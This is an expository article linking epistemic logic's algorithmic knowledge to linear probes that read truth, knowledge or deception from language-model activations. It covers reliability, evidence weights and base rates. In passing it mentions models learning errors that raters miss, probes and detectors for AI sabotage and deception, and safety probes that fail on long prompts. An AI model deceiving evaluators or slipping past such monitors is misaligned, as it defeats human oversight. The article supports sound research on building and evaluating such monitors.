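# Linear probes and latent-knowledge reporters as knowledge algorithms

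## Algorithmic knowledge, latent knowledge and linear probes

Algorithmic knowledge is a concept from epistemic logic, the branch of logic concerned with what agents know. An agent has algorithmic knowledge of a fact if a procedure, run on the information the agent holds, returns "Yes" for that fact. Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed the idea in 1994 to describe agents with limited computing power, such as card players, eavesdroppers and computers in a network. Researchers now use similar procedures to study large language models. They take the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence and feed them to a linear probe, a simple classifier that classifies the sentence as true or false. The logic is useful here because it distinguishes the information a system contains from the information a procedure can extract from it.

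### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic usually defines knowledge using possible worlds, which are the states of the world that fit an agent's information. The agent knows a fact if it is true in all of them. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day with no news of London. The walker knows it is sunny in San Francisco because that is true in every possible world, but does not know whether it is sunny in London because London is sunny in some of those worlds and rainy in others.

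For machines the phrase "fits the agent's information" has an exact meaning. The agent's local state is all the information it has at a given moment. An agent cannot tell two situations apart if its local state is the same in both. With K for "the agent knows that" and φ for any statement, the definition runs:

Kφ holds in a situation if and only if φ is true in every situation where the agent has that same local state.

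This is implicit knowledge. An outside observer, typically the system's designer, ascribes it to the agent based on what the agent's local state rules out. The agent doesn't need to compute anything or be able to answer questions. Fagin and colleagues ascribe this kind of knowledge even to wires, so we can apply the definition to a language model without first deciding whether the model has a mind. The model's local state consists of its weights (the fixed numbers that training produced), its input text, and the intermediate numbers it computes from them.

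Under this definition, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Suppose it knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. Both are then true in every situation compatible with its local state, so ψ is true in all of those situations too, and the agent knows ψ. The agent also knows every tautology, because tautologies are true in every situation. Logicians call this logical omniscience. It is an awkward result because it implies that anyone who knows the axioms of a mathematical theory also knows every theorem that follows from them, however long the proof.

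Real reasoners don't know everything that follows from what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* quotes Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 remark that a person may know p and fail to see that p entails q. Fagin and colleagues discuss the problem using a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads, who can work out from one another's answers whether they are muddy themselves. A child who is not very bright might have all the information needed and still be unable to say, yet on the possible-worlds definition that child knows the answer. A designer analysing a network from outside can accept this definition, but an agent that has to act on its knowledge must first be able to compute it.

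### Knowledge that an algorithm can compute

*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares four ways around the problem. One is to list the sentences the agent knows. Another is to require that the agent also be aware of a sentence before it counts as knowing it. A third is to allow "impossible worlds" in which the laws of logic fail. The fourth is to include computation in the definition of knowledge.

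That option comes from Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*. They split the local state into a pair (A, ℓ), where A is an algorithm and ℓ is the rest of the agent's data. The algorithm takes a statement φ together with ℓ and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The question mark means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ. With X for algorithmic (or explicit) knowledge:

Xφ holds if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

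Both "No" and "?" leave the agent without algorithmic knowledge of φ.

The algorithm is part of the agent's local state because otherwise every agent would trivially have an algorithm that correctly answers whether it knows φ. At any given moment the agent either knows φ or does not, so either the program that always returns "Yes" or the one that always returns "No" gives the right answer. But an agent able to run both cannot tell which to use. Fixing one algorithm in the local state avoids this problem. It also allows two agents with identical data to differ in what they explicitly know. For example, a blackjack expert and a novice can look at the same cards and compute different things from them.

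The answer "No" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. If the walker in San Francisco asks a correct algorithm whether it is sunny in London, the answer is "No" even if it is sunny there, and the answer to "it is not sunny in London" is also "No". Halpern and Pucella blur this distinction slightly when they informally describe "No" as meaning that the agent can compute that φ is false, but their formal condition on correct algorithms still uses the 1994 sense.

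Nothing so far requires the algorithm to be any good. Halpern and colleagues add two conditions. An algorithm A is sound if, for every statement φ and every situation in which the agent uses A with data ℓ,

- A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes" implies that Kφ holds, and
- A(φ, ℓ) = "No" implies that Kφ does not hold.

It is complete if, for every such statement and situation, it returns "Yes" or "No" and never "?".

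An algorithm is sound if it never gives a wrong answer, so one that returns "?" to everything is sound. An algorithm that always returns "No" is complete, even though it finds nothing the agent knows. "Complete" therefore does not have its everyday sense, and a different measure, recall, is needed for the share of known facts to which an algorithm returns "Yes".

Without soundness, X is a notion of belief. An algorithm can return "Yes" where Kφ fails, and one that always returns "Yes" would give its agent explicit "knowledge" of every statement and its negation. Halpern and colleagues accept this, arguing that agents do make mistakes. Pucella concedes in a footnote to *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* that the notion could be called belief, but keeps the word "knowledge" for consistency with the literature.

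If the algorithm is sound, Xφ implies Kφ by definition. Kφ in turn implies φ, because the actual situation is always among those compatible with the agent's local state. So a "Yes" from a sound algorithm guarantees that the statement is true.

If the algorithm is also complete, X and K coincide. Soundness means that Xφ implies Kφ. Conversely, suppose Kφ holds. A complete algorithm answers either "Yes" or "No", and soundness rules out "No", because that would imply that Kφ fails. So the answer is "Yes", and Xφ holds. But X then has every property of K, so logical omniscience returns. Completeness over all statements is also usually unrealistic for an agent with limited computing power.

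Halpern and colleagues therefore define a weaker version, in which the algorithm must give definite answers only on a chosen set of statements and a chosen set of local data. They also describe a useful algorithm that is sound but not complete, which answers queries to a database of logical formulas. Checking whether a query follows from the database can be infeasible, so the algorithm runs a faster test that never accepts a wrong inference. It returns "Yes" if the query passes and "?" if not, so some valid consequences get a "?".

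Their example from cryptography best shows how far K and X can differ. Two agents receive the same encrypted message, but only agent i has the secret key. The encryption function is public, and the encrypted text carries all the information about the original message. Agent j therefore implicitly knows the content, because the message is the same in every situation compatible with what j holds. But recovering it without the key would take a great deal of computing power, so j's implicit knowledge is of no practical use. Agent i has an efficient decryption algorithm and explicitly knows the message. Pucella points out that a security claim often needs both notions, as in "Alice implicitly knows that the eavesdropper does not explicitly know the secret".

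The key can count as part of either i's data or i's algorithm, and Halpern and colleagues leave that choice to whoever describes the system. A similar choice arises with a language model. The model's internal numbers may contain the answer to a question, much as the encrypted text contains the message, and a researcher may have found a way to decode them. The decoder is then a knowledge algorithm that runs on the model's data, but the researcher built it, and the model itself may have nothing like it.

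### Activations and linear probes

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*), so a ten-token sentence produces 40,960 numbers at every layer. A probe needs an input of fixed length, so researchers take either the vector at the last token, from which the model generates the next one, or the average of the vectors over all tokens.

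Call that vector h. A linear probe consists of a weight vector w of the same length and a single number b, and it computes

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

If the score exceeds a threshold, usually zero, the probe returns "Yes". Many papers first pass the score through a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1 so that it looks like a probability. A score of zero then becomes 0.5. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) defines its probes this way and uses them to test whether a model's activations encode which option of a multiple-choice question is correct.

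The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. When true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction. The probe is kept linear on purpose. Goel and colleagues argue that a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by learning a complicated boundary that matches no direction in the model, whereas a linear probe succeeds only if the information is already laid out in a simple form. Where researchers have tried both, the flexible classifier is often only slightly more accurate. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on three models and four datasets, and the two perform almost identically at each layer.

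To fit a probe, the researcher needs labeled statements. Fitting changes only w and b, and the language model stays frozen. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count the need for labels among the method's main difficulties, because the researcher must define a concept precisely enough to label examples of it, so a probe can only find concepts the researcher was already looking for.

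Logistic regression is a common way to fit a probe. It gives each statement a label y, +1 for true and −1 for false, and chooses w and b to minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y·score)) over all the statements. The loss for a statement is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows steadily as the score moves to the wrong side. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses this loss to fit a separate probe at each of six layers to detect sabotage and deception. It labels falsehoods +1, so a high score is a warning, but this convention varies from paper to paper.

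A difference-of-means probe is simpler and needs no optimisation. It sets w to the difference between the average activation of the true statements and that of the false ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) runs this probe and a logistic one on medical questions, and places the threshold midway between the two class averages after projecting them onto w.

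An invented example in which each activation has two numbers shows the whole procedure. The probe is fitted on the first four statements and tested on the last four.

| Statement | Activation h | Score 2h₁ + h₂ − 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True, for fitting | (4, 1) | 3.5 |
| True, for fitting | (2, 3) | 1.5 |
| False, for fitting | (0, 1) | −4.5 |
| False, for fitting | (2, 1) | −0.5 |
| True, new | (3, 3) | 3.5 |
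| True, new | (1, 2) | −1.5 |
| False, new | (1, 1) | −2.5 |
| False, new | (2, 2) | 0.5 |

The true statements used for fitting average (3, 2) and the false ones average (1, 1), so the difference is w = (2, 1). Projected onto w, the averages are 8 and 3. Their midpoint is 5.5, so b = −5.5. The probe sorts all four fitting statements correctly. With the threshold at zero, it sorts two of the four new statements correctly.

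The probe's scores are better than its verdicts, which look like guessing. A standard way to measure this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Goel and colleagues write it as the probability that a randomly drawn positive item scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. The four new statements form four true–false pairs, and the true statement scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe with an AUROC of 0 ranks every pair the wrong way round, so flipping its sign would make the ranking perfect.

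AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and for that reason *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) adopts it as its main measure. A knowledge algorithm, though, has to return an answer, and for that somebody must pick a threshold. Goel and colleagues by default choose the one that maximises the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms. In the example, raising the threshold from 0 to 2 removes the one wrong "Yes" and leaves the AUROC at 0.75. A probe with a single threshold always returns "Yes" or "No" and is therefore complete in the 1994 sense. Two thresholds make room for "?". With "Yes" above 2, "No" below −2 and "?" in between, the toy probe makes no mistakes on the new statements and leaves two of them open. (It helps, of course, to choose the thresholds with the answers in view.)

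Papers also tend to report the AUROC for the best of a model's dozens of layers. If they use the same data to choose the layer and to measure performance, the figure comes out somewhat too high. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which probes for whether a model's attempt at a problem will pass, reports the maximum over layers and states that it kept no separate data for choosing the layer.

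The labels also mark statements as true or false, so a low score means "false", whereas "No" from a knowledge algorithm means "the agent does not know it". The two agree on false statements, because nobody can know a falsehood. But if a statement is true and the model does not know it, a "Yes" from the probe is unsound even though it matches the label, because it implies that the model knows the statement.

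### Contrast pairs

Many experiments on truth use pairs of texts. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and complete it once with "Yes" and once with "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, in which exactly one is true. The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations for each.

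The two texts differ in their last word as well as in truth, so a probe may pick up the word instead. To remove the constant shift that the word produces, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. Any remaining difference within a pair is more likely to be related to the answer.

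Pairs also allow a check that needs no labels. If a probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to the "Yes" text and 0.7 to the "No" text, it is inconsistent, because the two should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues average the first probability with one minus the second, which here gives 0.55, barely a "Yes". They also use the requirement to fit a probe without labels, a method called contrast-consistent search.

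### Latent knowledge

Latent knowledge is information that a model has but that its outputs do not reveal, or that the people evaluating it cannot check. Burns and colleagues explain why asking a model what it knows may fail. A model trained to imitate human text can learn to repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce answers that people rate highly can learn to give errors that the raters do not notice. In both cases the model may still represent the truth internally, because the truth is useful for many tasks, and its activations would then be a better place to look than its answers. Proposals to train a reporter, a component that answers questions about what a model knows by reading its internal state, rest on the same hope. In a recent example, Goel and colleagues gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. A linear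 probe distinguished the corrupted problems from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every variant. The models' stated confidence was of little help, because it was almost always one of two extreme values and the answers were wrong about equally often at both. Although the probe detected the corruption, it did hardly better than chance at predicting which corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer.

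## Formal analysis: a probe treated as a knowledge algorithm

Goel and colleagues' probe was nearly perfect at detecting whether a problem was corrupted, but close to useless at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. How good a probe is depends on the question it is used to answer, and writing the probe as a knowledge algorithm makes that question explicit. The mapping from probes to knowledge algorithms extends Halpern's framework and is not part of the original. Other work applies epistemic logic to language models differently. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), for instance, expresses several philosophical definitions of knowledge in a standard logic called S4.

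### From a sentence to an answer

A knowledge algorithm takes a statement φ along with the local state ℓ. A probe takes only one activation vector h, so something has to lead from φ to h:

1. The researcher writes φ as a sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and gives it to the model as input.
2. The model processes the sentence, which fixes the local state ℓ.
3. The researcher copies the vector h at a chosen layer and token.
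4. The probe scores h and returns "Yes" or "No".

Unlike a database query, which doesn't change the data, asking the question changes the local state, because the sentence becomes part of the input. The probe can therefore answer only about the sentence the model has just processed. If someone asks about Oslo while the activations come from the sentence about Riga, there is no suitable h, and the algorithm has to return "?". When the question and state match, a one-threshold probe is trivially complete, since a probe with random weights would be too.

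The choice of token matters. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until "Latvia" is added. Yet Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) show in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that common probes confidently classify words such as "the" and "city" as true or false. They also object to reading only the last token, because this assumes that the model carries the signal to the end of the sentence.

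Returning "?" for scores between two thresholds helps little with unfamiliar inputs. A linear score has no upper limit, so an activation unlike anything in the fitting data can score far above the upper threshold and get a "Yes". *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019) describes a classifier that decides whether to abstain by finding the training examples closest to an input, both in the raw data and in the network's hidden layers. If they all belong to one class, it outputs "I know". It has separate outputs for inputs whose neighbours belong to different classes and for inputs far from all training data, and a probe could return "?" in both cases.

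### Whose knowledge a "Yes" reports

In the logic, the subscript on X identifies the agent that the algorithm belongs to. A probe doesn't come assigned to an agent, and there are three ways to assign it to one.

If the agent is the model, a "Yes" means that the model algorithmically knows φ. This requires the model to have the algorithm, but the probe belongs to the researcher who fitted it. Being able to read information from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it in that form. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), linear probes could read the carries in arithmetic problems, but pushing the activations along the probes' directions did not change the carries as intended.

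If the agent is the researcher, who holds the activations as data, the probe is a measuring instrument. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, discuss a similar case, a robot that uses a noisy sensor to judge its distance from a wall. They treat the sensor reading as part of the robot's algorithm and leave it to the modeler to ensure that the algorithm uses only information the robot has. The researcher can use a probe as a truth detector, to test whether φ is true, or as a knowledge detector, to test whether the model knows φ.

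Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make the same distinction between a model knowing something and people learning it from the model. People learn from dictionaries, and they can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. Likewise, a truth detector requires only that people can learn what is true from the model, whether or not the model knows it.

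The detectors' correct answers differ in one row:

| Situation | Test label | Truth detector | Knowledge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ is true and the model knows it | True | Yes | Yes |
| φ is true and the model does not know it | True | Yes | No |
| φ is false | False | No | No |

If the probe counts as the model's own algorithm, the correct answers to φ are those in the last column.

Test labels do not distinguish the first row from the second. Suppose a test contains 100 true statements, of which the model knows 80, and the probe returns "Yes" to 95. The probe is 95% accurate against the labels, but at least 15 of its "Yes" answers are unsound as reports of the model's knowledge, and nobody can identify which ones.

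A truth detector can match every label and still be unsound. The researcher knows φ only if φ is true in every situation in which the researcher would have the same data. A "Yes" can match the label by luck even though φ is false in some of those situations.

According to Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, one flawed assumption of earlier probing work is that a statement's label matches the model's knowledge. A person can use a map to label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" false, but Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. Their probe therefore has a third class, "neither", which they fit on statements about invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

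That third class corresponds closely to the 1994 meaning of "No", the San Francisco walker's answer both to "it is sunny in London" and to its negation. A verdict of "true" becomes "Yes" to φ and "No" to its negation, "false" becomes the reverse, and "neither" becomes "No" to both. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also use conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels guaranteed to contain the correct one with a chosen probability. This makes "?" a possible answer too: if the set is {true, neither}, the algorithm should return "?" to φ but can still return "No" to its negation.

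However, the guarantee covers the dataset's label. Invented names are the easy cases, because no model can know anything about them. But a real city is labeled "true" or "false" even if the model never learned about it.

Without labels for what a model knows, researchers need other evidence. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that accuracy alone does not identify a model's beliefs, and that coherence alone does not either, because many internal structures could approximately satisfy the rules of probability. It also requires that the representation work uniformly across subjects and that the model use it. Deception detectors have the same problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that testing one requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks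 them.

### Implicit knowledge in mathematics

Labels for the model's knowledge are easy to get in mathematics, but only because the definition of K is too broad there. Halpern and Pucella give the example of Alice, whose local state contains a number n and who wants to know whether n is prime. The number is the same in every situation compatible with her local state, and whether a number is prime doesn't depend on the situation. So Alice implicitly knows whether n is prime, even if she has no idea how to find out.

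Likewise, a language model with "1,000,003 is prime" in its input implicitly knows that this is true, even if its weights are random numbers. The second row of the table is therefore empty for mathematical statements. A truth detector and a knowledge detector have the same correct answers, and every correct "Yes" is sound. But we learn nothing about the model from this soundness, because a pocket calculator given the same prompt would be just as sound.

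Halpern and Pucella avoid this problem by using impossible worlds. They add one world in which n is prime and several in which it is composite, even though arithmetic rules out one kind or the other. Alice has the same local state in all of them, so she doesn't know in advance whether n is prime, and an algorithm that tests n can give her evidence.

For a language model, an analyst has to choose which impossible worlds to admit. To say that a model knows that 7 + 5 = 12 but not the factors of some 300-digit number, the analyst would exclude worlds where the sum is different and keep worlds where the factors are different. That choice requires an account of what the model can compute, which the probe was meant to provide.

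K can be too strict for facts about the world. If every text about Riga were wrong and the city were in Estonia, the model would have the same weights and activations. If the analyst counts that situation as possible, the model does not know that Riga is in Latvia, though it may know this if the analyst leaves the situation out. Halpern and Pucella remark about their sensor that "a poor model will lead to poor results". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid the all-or-nothing condition by counting a statement as true for the model if its probability, given what the model has learned, reaches a threshold. This definition is more realistic, but it does not guarantee that whatever the model knows is true.

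### Reliability and evidence

No probe in use is sound, so we need to ask what we can conclude from a "Yes" that is sometimes wrong. Halpern and Pucella answer this question for randomized algorithms. For example, Alice can test whether a number n is prime with Michael Rabin's primality test, which picks a random number below n and runs a quick check. If n is prime, the check always passes. If n is composite, the check fails for at least half of the numbers she could pick. Her algorithm returns "Yes" if the check passes and "No" if it fails.

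An algorithm is (α, β)-reliable for φ if

- in every situation where φ is true, it returns "Yes" with probability at least α, and
- in every situation where φ is false, it returns "Yes" with probability at most β.

Alice's test is (1, ½)-reliable for "n is prime". The definition covers every situation, so α and β describe the worst case. The robot's sensor gives the true distance to the wall half the time, one unit too many a quarter of the time, and one unit too few a quarter of the time. To test whether the wall is at most 10 units away, the algorithm answers "Yes" if the reading is 10 or less. It always answers "Yes" at a distance of 9, three times in four at 10, and one time in four at 11. The algorithm is therefore (¾, ¼)-reliable, even if the robot is rarely at 10 or 11. A probe that accepts 99% of true statements about cities and 60% of true statements about medicines averages about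 80% on an even mixture, but its α over the two subjects is 0.60.

To measure what an answer contributes, Halpern and Pucella use a weight of evidence. The weight that "Yes" gives to φ is

P("Yes" if φ is true) / [P("Yes" if φ is true) + P("Yes" if φ is false)].

Suppose Bob has a coin that is either fair or double-headed, and he answers "double-headed" after seeing one toss land heads. The weight is 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3. The formula doesn't take into account how common double-headed coins are, so the weight is not, in general, the probability that Bob's coin is double-headed.

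The main result connects reliability to evidence. If a complete algorithm is (α, β)-reliable for φ, returns "Yes", and the agent considers φ possible, then the weight of evidence for φ is at least

α / (α + β).

The proof is short. Take any situation compatible with the agent's local state in which φ is true, and any in which φ is false. Let x and y be the probabilities of "Yes" in the two situations. Reliability gives x ≥ α and y ≤ β, so xβ ≥ αy. Adding xα to both sides gives x(α + β) ≥ α(x + y), and dividing gives x/(x + y) ≥ α/(α + β). This holds for every such pair of situations, so it also holds for the lowest weight. If the agent's local state rules out every situation in which φ is false, the weight is simply 1. (The formula needs α and β not both to be zero, and Halpern and Pucella treat that case separately.)

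The proviso that the agent considers φ possible means that the agent does not implicitly know that φ is false. Without it, there may be no situation where φ is true to put into the formula. In mathematics, the proviso excludes exactly the cases that matter. When Alice's test wrongly returns "Yes" for a composite number, she already implicitly knows that the number isn't prime, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the test is right, the weight is 1 regardless of how the test behaves. The bound is informative only when impossible worlds are included, and then a "Yes" for Alice has a weight of at least 2/3.

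Similarly, if the agent doesn't already know φ, the weight of evidence for φ after a "No" is at most (1 − α)/(2 − α − β), provided that α and β are not both 1. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.05, the weight of evidence for φ is at least 0.95 after a "Yes" and at most 0.05 after a "No".

The strength of a "Yes" as evidence depends on the ratio of α to β. An algorithm that accepts half of the true statements and one in 200 of the false ones has a bound of 0.5/0.505, or 0.99, so its "Yes" is stronger evidence than that of the (0.95, 0.05) algorithm. When β is zero, a "Yes" shows that the statement is true, however small α is.

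### Negation

The definition of a knowledge algorithm allows an algorithm to return "Yes" to both "Riga is in Latvia" and "Riga is not in Latvia", so evidence for φ implies nothing about the evidence for its negation. Halpern and Pucella therefore define algorithms that respect negation, which answer a negated query by reversing the answer to the original query. If such an algorithm is complete and (α, β)-reliable for φ, it is (1 − β, 1 − α)-reliable for the negation. After a "Yes" to φ, the evidence for the negation is then at most β/(α + β).

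A probe doesn't automatically respect negation. A sentence and its negation produce different activation vectors, and their scores can both be positive. The averaging rule that Burns and colleagues apply to contrast pairs enforces negation, because swapping the two texts changes the probability from p to 1 − p.

Respecting negation makes an algorithm's answers consistent but not more accurate, since an algorithm that gets every answer wrong also respects negation. It can even harm a knowledge detector, because a complete algorithm that respects negation is unsound wherever the agent is ignorant. If the algorithm returns "Yes" to φ, soundness requires that the agent know φ. If it returns "No", it must return "Yes" to the negation, and soundness then requires that the agent know φ is false. The algorithm can therefore be sound only if the agent knows the answer to every question.

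A probe can avoid this problem by returning "?", but the effect depends on which of Halpern and Pucella's two versions of the definition it follows. In the weak version, answering "?" to φ means answering "?" to its negation, while in the strong version it means answering "Yes" to the negation, which again claims knowledge that the agent may lack. A probe with a "?" band should therefore follow the weak version.

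### Where the randomness comes from

A linear probe is deterministic, unlike Rabin's test, which tosses coins. If the model's weights, the prompt and the probe are all fixed, the probability of "Yes" in any situation is either 0 or 1. This greatly affects reliability.

A deterministic probe on a fixed prompt is either perfect for φ or not reliable in any useful sense. In each situation, it outputs "Yes" with probability 0 or 1. If it is (α, β)-reliable for φ, a single miss therefore forces α to be 0, and a single false alarm forces β to be 1. In either case, the bound α/(α + β) is at most ½ or undefined.

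A probe also cannot be perfect unless the local state determines whether φ is true. If φ is true in one situation and false in another with the same local state, the probe receives the same vector in both and is wrong in one of them.

When someone reports that a probe is 95% accurate, the percentage must therefore refer to something that varies. Halpern and Pucella's mathematics is flexible about what that is. They pass the results of the coin tosses to the algorithm as an additional input, and they require neither a fair coin nor independent tosses. Researchers can put other random choices in the place of the coin:

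| What varies at random | What α = 0.95 means |
|---|---|
| The statement, drawn from a collection | The probe returns "Yes" to 95% of the true statements in the collection |
| The wording of one true statement | The probe returns "Yes" to 95% of its paraphrases |
| The data or random seed used to fit the probe | 95% of the refitted probes return "Yes" to one true statement |

Most published accuracies come from varying the statement, which changes the query to "the statement drawn from this collection is true". The resulting accuracy doesn't apply to any particular statement in the collection. A probe with 95% accuracy may reject the remaining 5% of statements in every wording and after every refitting, in which case α for each of them is 0. *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* likewise criticizes cross-validation accuracy, a standard average over held-out data, because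 it doesn't justify trust in an individual answer. A probe's accuracy is also specific to one collection, and α can differ for another.

Alice can make her test as reliable as she likes by repeating it. After 20 independent rounds, a composite number passes with a probability of less than one in a million. Repetition doesn't make a probe more reliable, because it gives the same answer every time it is run on the same prompt. Paraphrasing the statement helps only to the extent that errors on different wordings are independent, and if the model has learned a common misconception, the probe may well be wrong on all of them.

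### Base rates

The weight of evidence leaves out how likely φ was to begin with. Halpern and Pucella show how to add this. If the weight is e and the prior probability is p, Bayes' rule gives a posterior probability of

ep / [ep + (1 − e)(1 − p)].

At p = ½ the posterior equals e. The bound α/(α + β) is thus the probability that a "Yes" is correct when true and false statements are equally common. Datasets of labeled statements are usually close to balanced. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's dataset of cities, for example, contains 1,392 true affirmative statements and 1,358 false ones.

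Take a probe that returns "Yes" to exactly 95% of true statements and 5% of false ones. On a balanced test, a "Yes" is correct with probability 0.95. Now use the probe to find the capital of a country among 50 candidate cities, so that the prior for each candidate is 0.02. The probe accepts the right city with probability 0.95, and on average it also accepts 49 × 0.05 = 2.45 wrong ones. A "Yes" is now correct with probability

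0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049) ≈ 0.28.

The probe and its AUROC haven't changed. A "No" is still very informative, because it lowers the probability that a candidate is right from 2% to about 0.1%.

When nobody knows the prior, a user can still calculate how high it must be for a "Yes" to give a chosen posterior. Halpern and Pucella note that a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm gives a posterior of at least 0.9 as long as the prior is at least 0.01. For the (0.95, 0.05) probe, the prior has to be at least 0.32. A user therefore needs grounds to believe that at least about a third of the statements are true before a "Yes" justifies 90% confidence.

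Faults and attacks often have low base rates. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models on checking whether citations are genuine. If 2% of citations are faulty, only 4% of the citations GPT-5.1 flags are actually faulty. This implies that the model flags a faulty citation only about twice as often as a good one. Two DeepSeek models catch at least 89% of the faulty citations, but they flag so many good ones that fewer than 3% of their flags are correct.

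*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. If one interaction in 100 is an attack, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. If one in 1,000 is, the share drops to 8.3%. Reducing the wrongful interruptions to 0.1% raises it back to 47.4%, so when the base rate is very low, it is better to work on lowering β, the rate of wrongful interruptions, than on raising α, the share of attacks stopped.

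### Reliable answers that fall short of knowledge

Even a high posterior may not amount to knowledge. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh 2023) describes a hospital that trains a classifier to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. The positive and negative images come from different collections, with different amounts of space above the patient's shoulders, and the classifier uses that difference. It may be accurate in practice, but a correct diagnosis then depends partly on how the patient was standing. A classifier can also be accurate just because a disease is rare. If 2% of patients have the disease, a classifier that almost never reports it is right about 98% of the time.

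Vandenburgh's test for knowledge is the safety condition from epistemology. A belief is safe if it is also true in the nearby possible situations in which one would form the same belief. Someone who reads a stopped clock showing 8:14 at 8:14 forms a true belief that isn't safe, because a minute later they would form the same belief and be wrong.

Safety is a standard between soundness and average accuracy. Soundness requires φ to be true in every situation with the same local state, including far-fetched ones. Average accuracy allows errors in any situation, provided they are rare. Safety allows no errors in nearby situations but places no limit on errors in distant ones.

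A truth probe could easily fail this test. Suppose a probe responds to how often two names occur together in print. It correctly returns "Yes" to "Paris is in France", but it would also return "Yes" to "Paris is not in France", so its first answer was right for a reason unrelated to whether the sentence is true. If the test set contains few negations, such errors will barely lower the probe's accuracy. Vandenburgh proposes to expose such shortcuts by changing the feature of interest while holding everything else constant. For example, if a classifier identifies a gull against a background of water, one replaces the gull with a warbler and leaves the water.

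Vandenburgh does not equate safety with using only the right features. Suppose a classifier has to report whether x is 1, given x and an irrelevant y, both either 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and answers "Yes" if z is above 0.5. Because z depends on y, the classifier's workings would look suspicious, yet its answer is right in all four cases. Similarly, a probe direction that partly encodes something irrelevant is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that the probe's answers are unsafe.

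Safety also depends on the cases a classifier is applied to. A Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid can be safe in a hospital with almost no SARS patients. In a hospital with many, all of its Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because each patient could easily have been a SARS patient instead. The classic parallel in philosophy is a driver in a district full of fake barns who happens to look at a real one. A probe's "Yes" can likewise become unsafe when the mix of statements it is applied to changes.

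The condition's weak point is the word "nearby". Vandenburgh shows that it can't be defined as distance between data points. Most pixels in an x-ray change if the patient moves a few centimetres, even though the situation is almost the same. And if a hacker replaces a healthy patient's x-ray with a copy of a sick patient's, the two images are identical although the patients' situations are far apart. The same objection applies to distance between activation vectors, so judging whether a probe's answer is safe remains partly a philosophical matter.

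Halpern and Pucella let an agent act once the posterior is high enough, whereas Vandenburgh holds that acting on an answer, or ceasing to inquire, requires knowledge. Vandenburgh cites the legal example that a court should not hold a bus company liable for a crash merely because it runs 80% of the buses in town. Reliabilists reply that odd features matter only if they reduce accuracy in practice. Halpern and Pucella's rule seems adequate for a filter that handles millions of prompts, where the total number of errors is what matters, as long as the mix of prompts stays stable. Vandenburgh's requirement is more persuasive when a single answer decides something serious, such as whether a particular model lied on a particular occasion.

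### Programs that act on a probe

From the start, Halpern and colleagues were concerned with how agents act on what they know. Designers of distributed systems write rules such as "once A knows that B has received the message, A stops sending it". If "knows" means implicit knowledge, no computer can run this rule directly. For example, A may have received a message from C that C could only have sent after B received the original. A then implicitly knows that B has it, but in practice A waits for an acknowledgement. Halpern and colleagues call a program algorithmic if its tests refer to X, so that the agent can compute every condition.

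"If the probe returns 'Yes', block the prompt" is a program of this kind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Running them takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Their main weakness is fragility. For example, probes fitted on short prompts failed on long ones.

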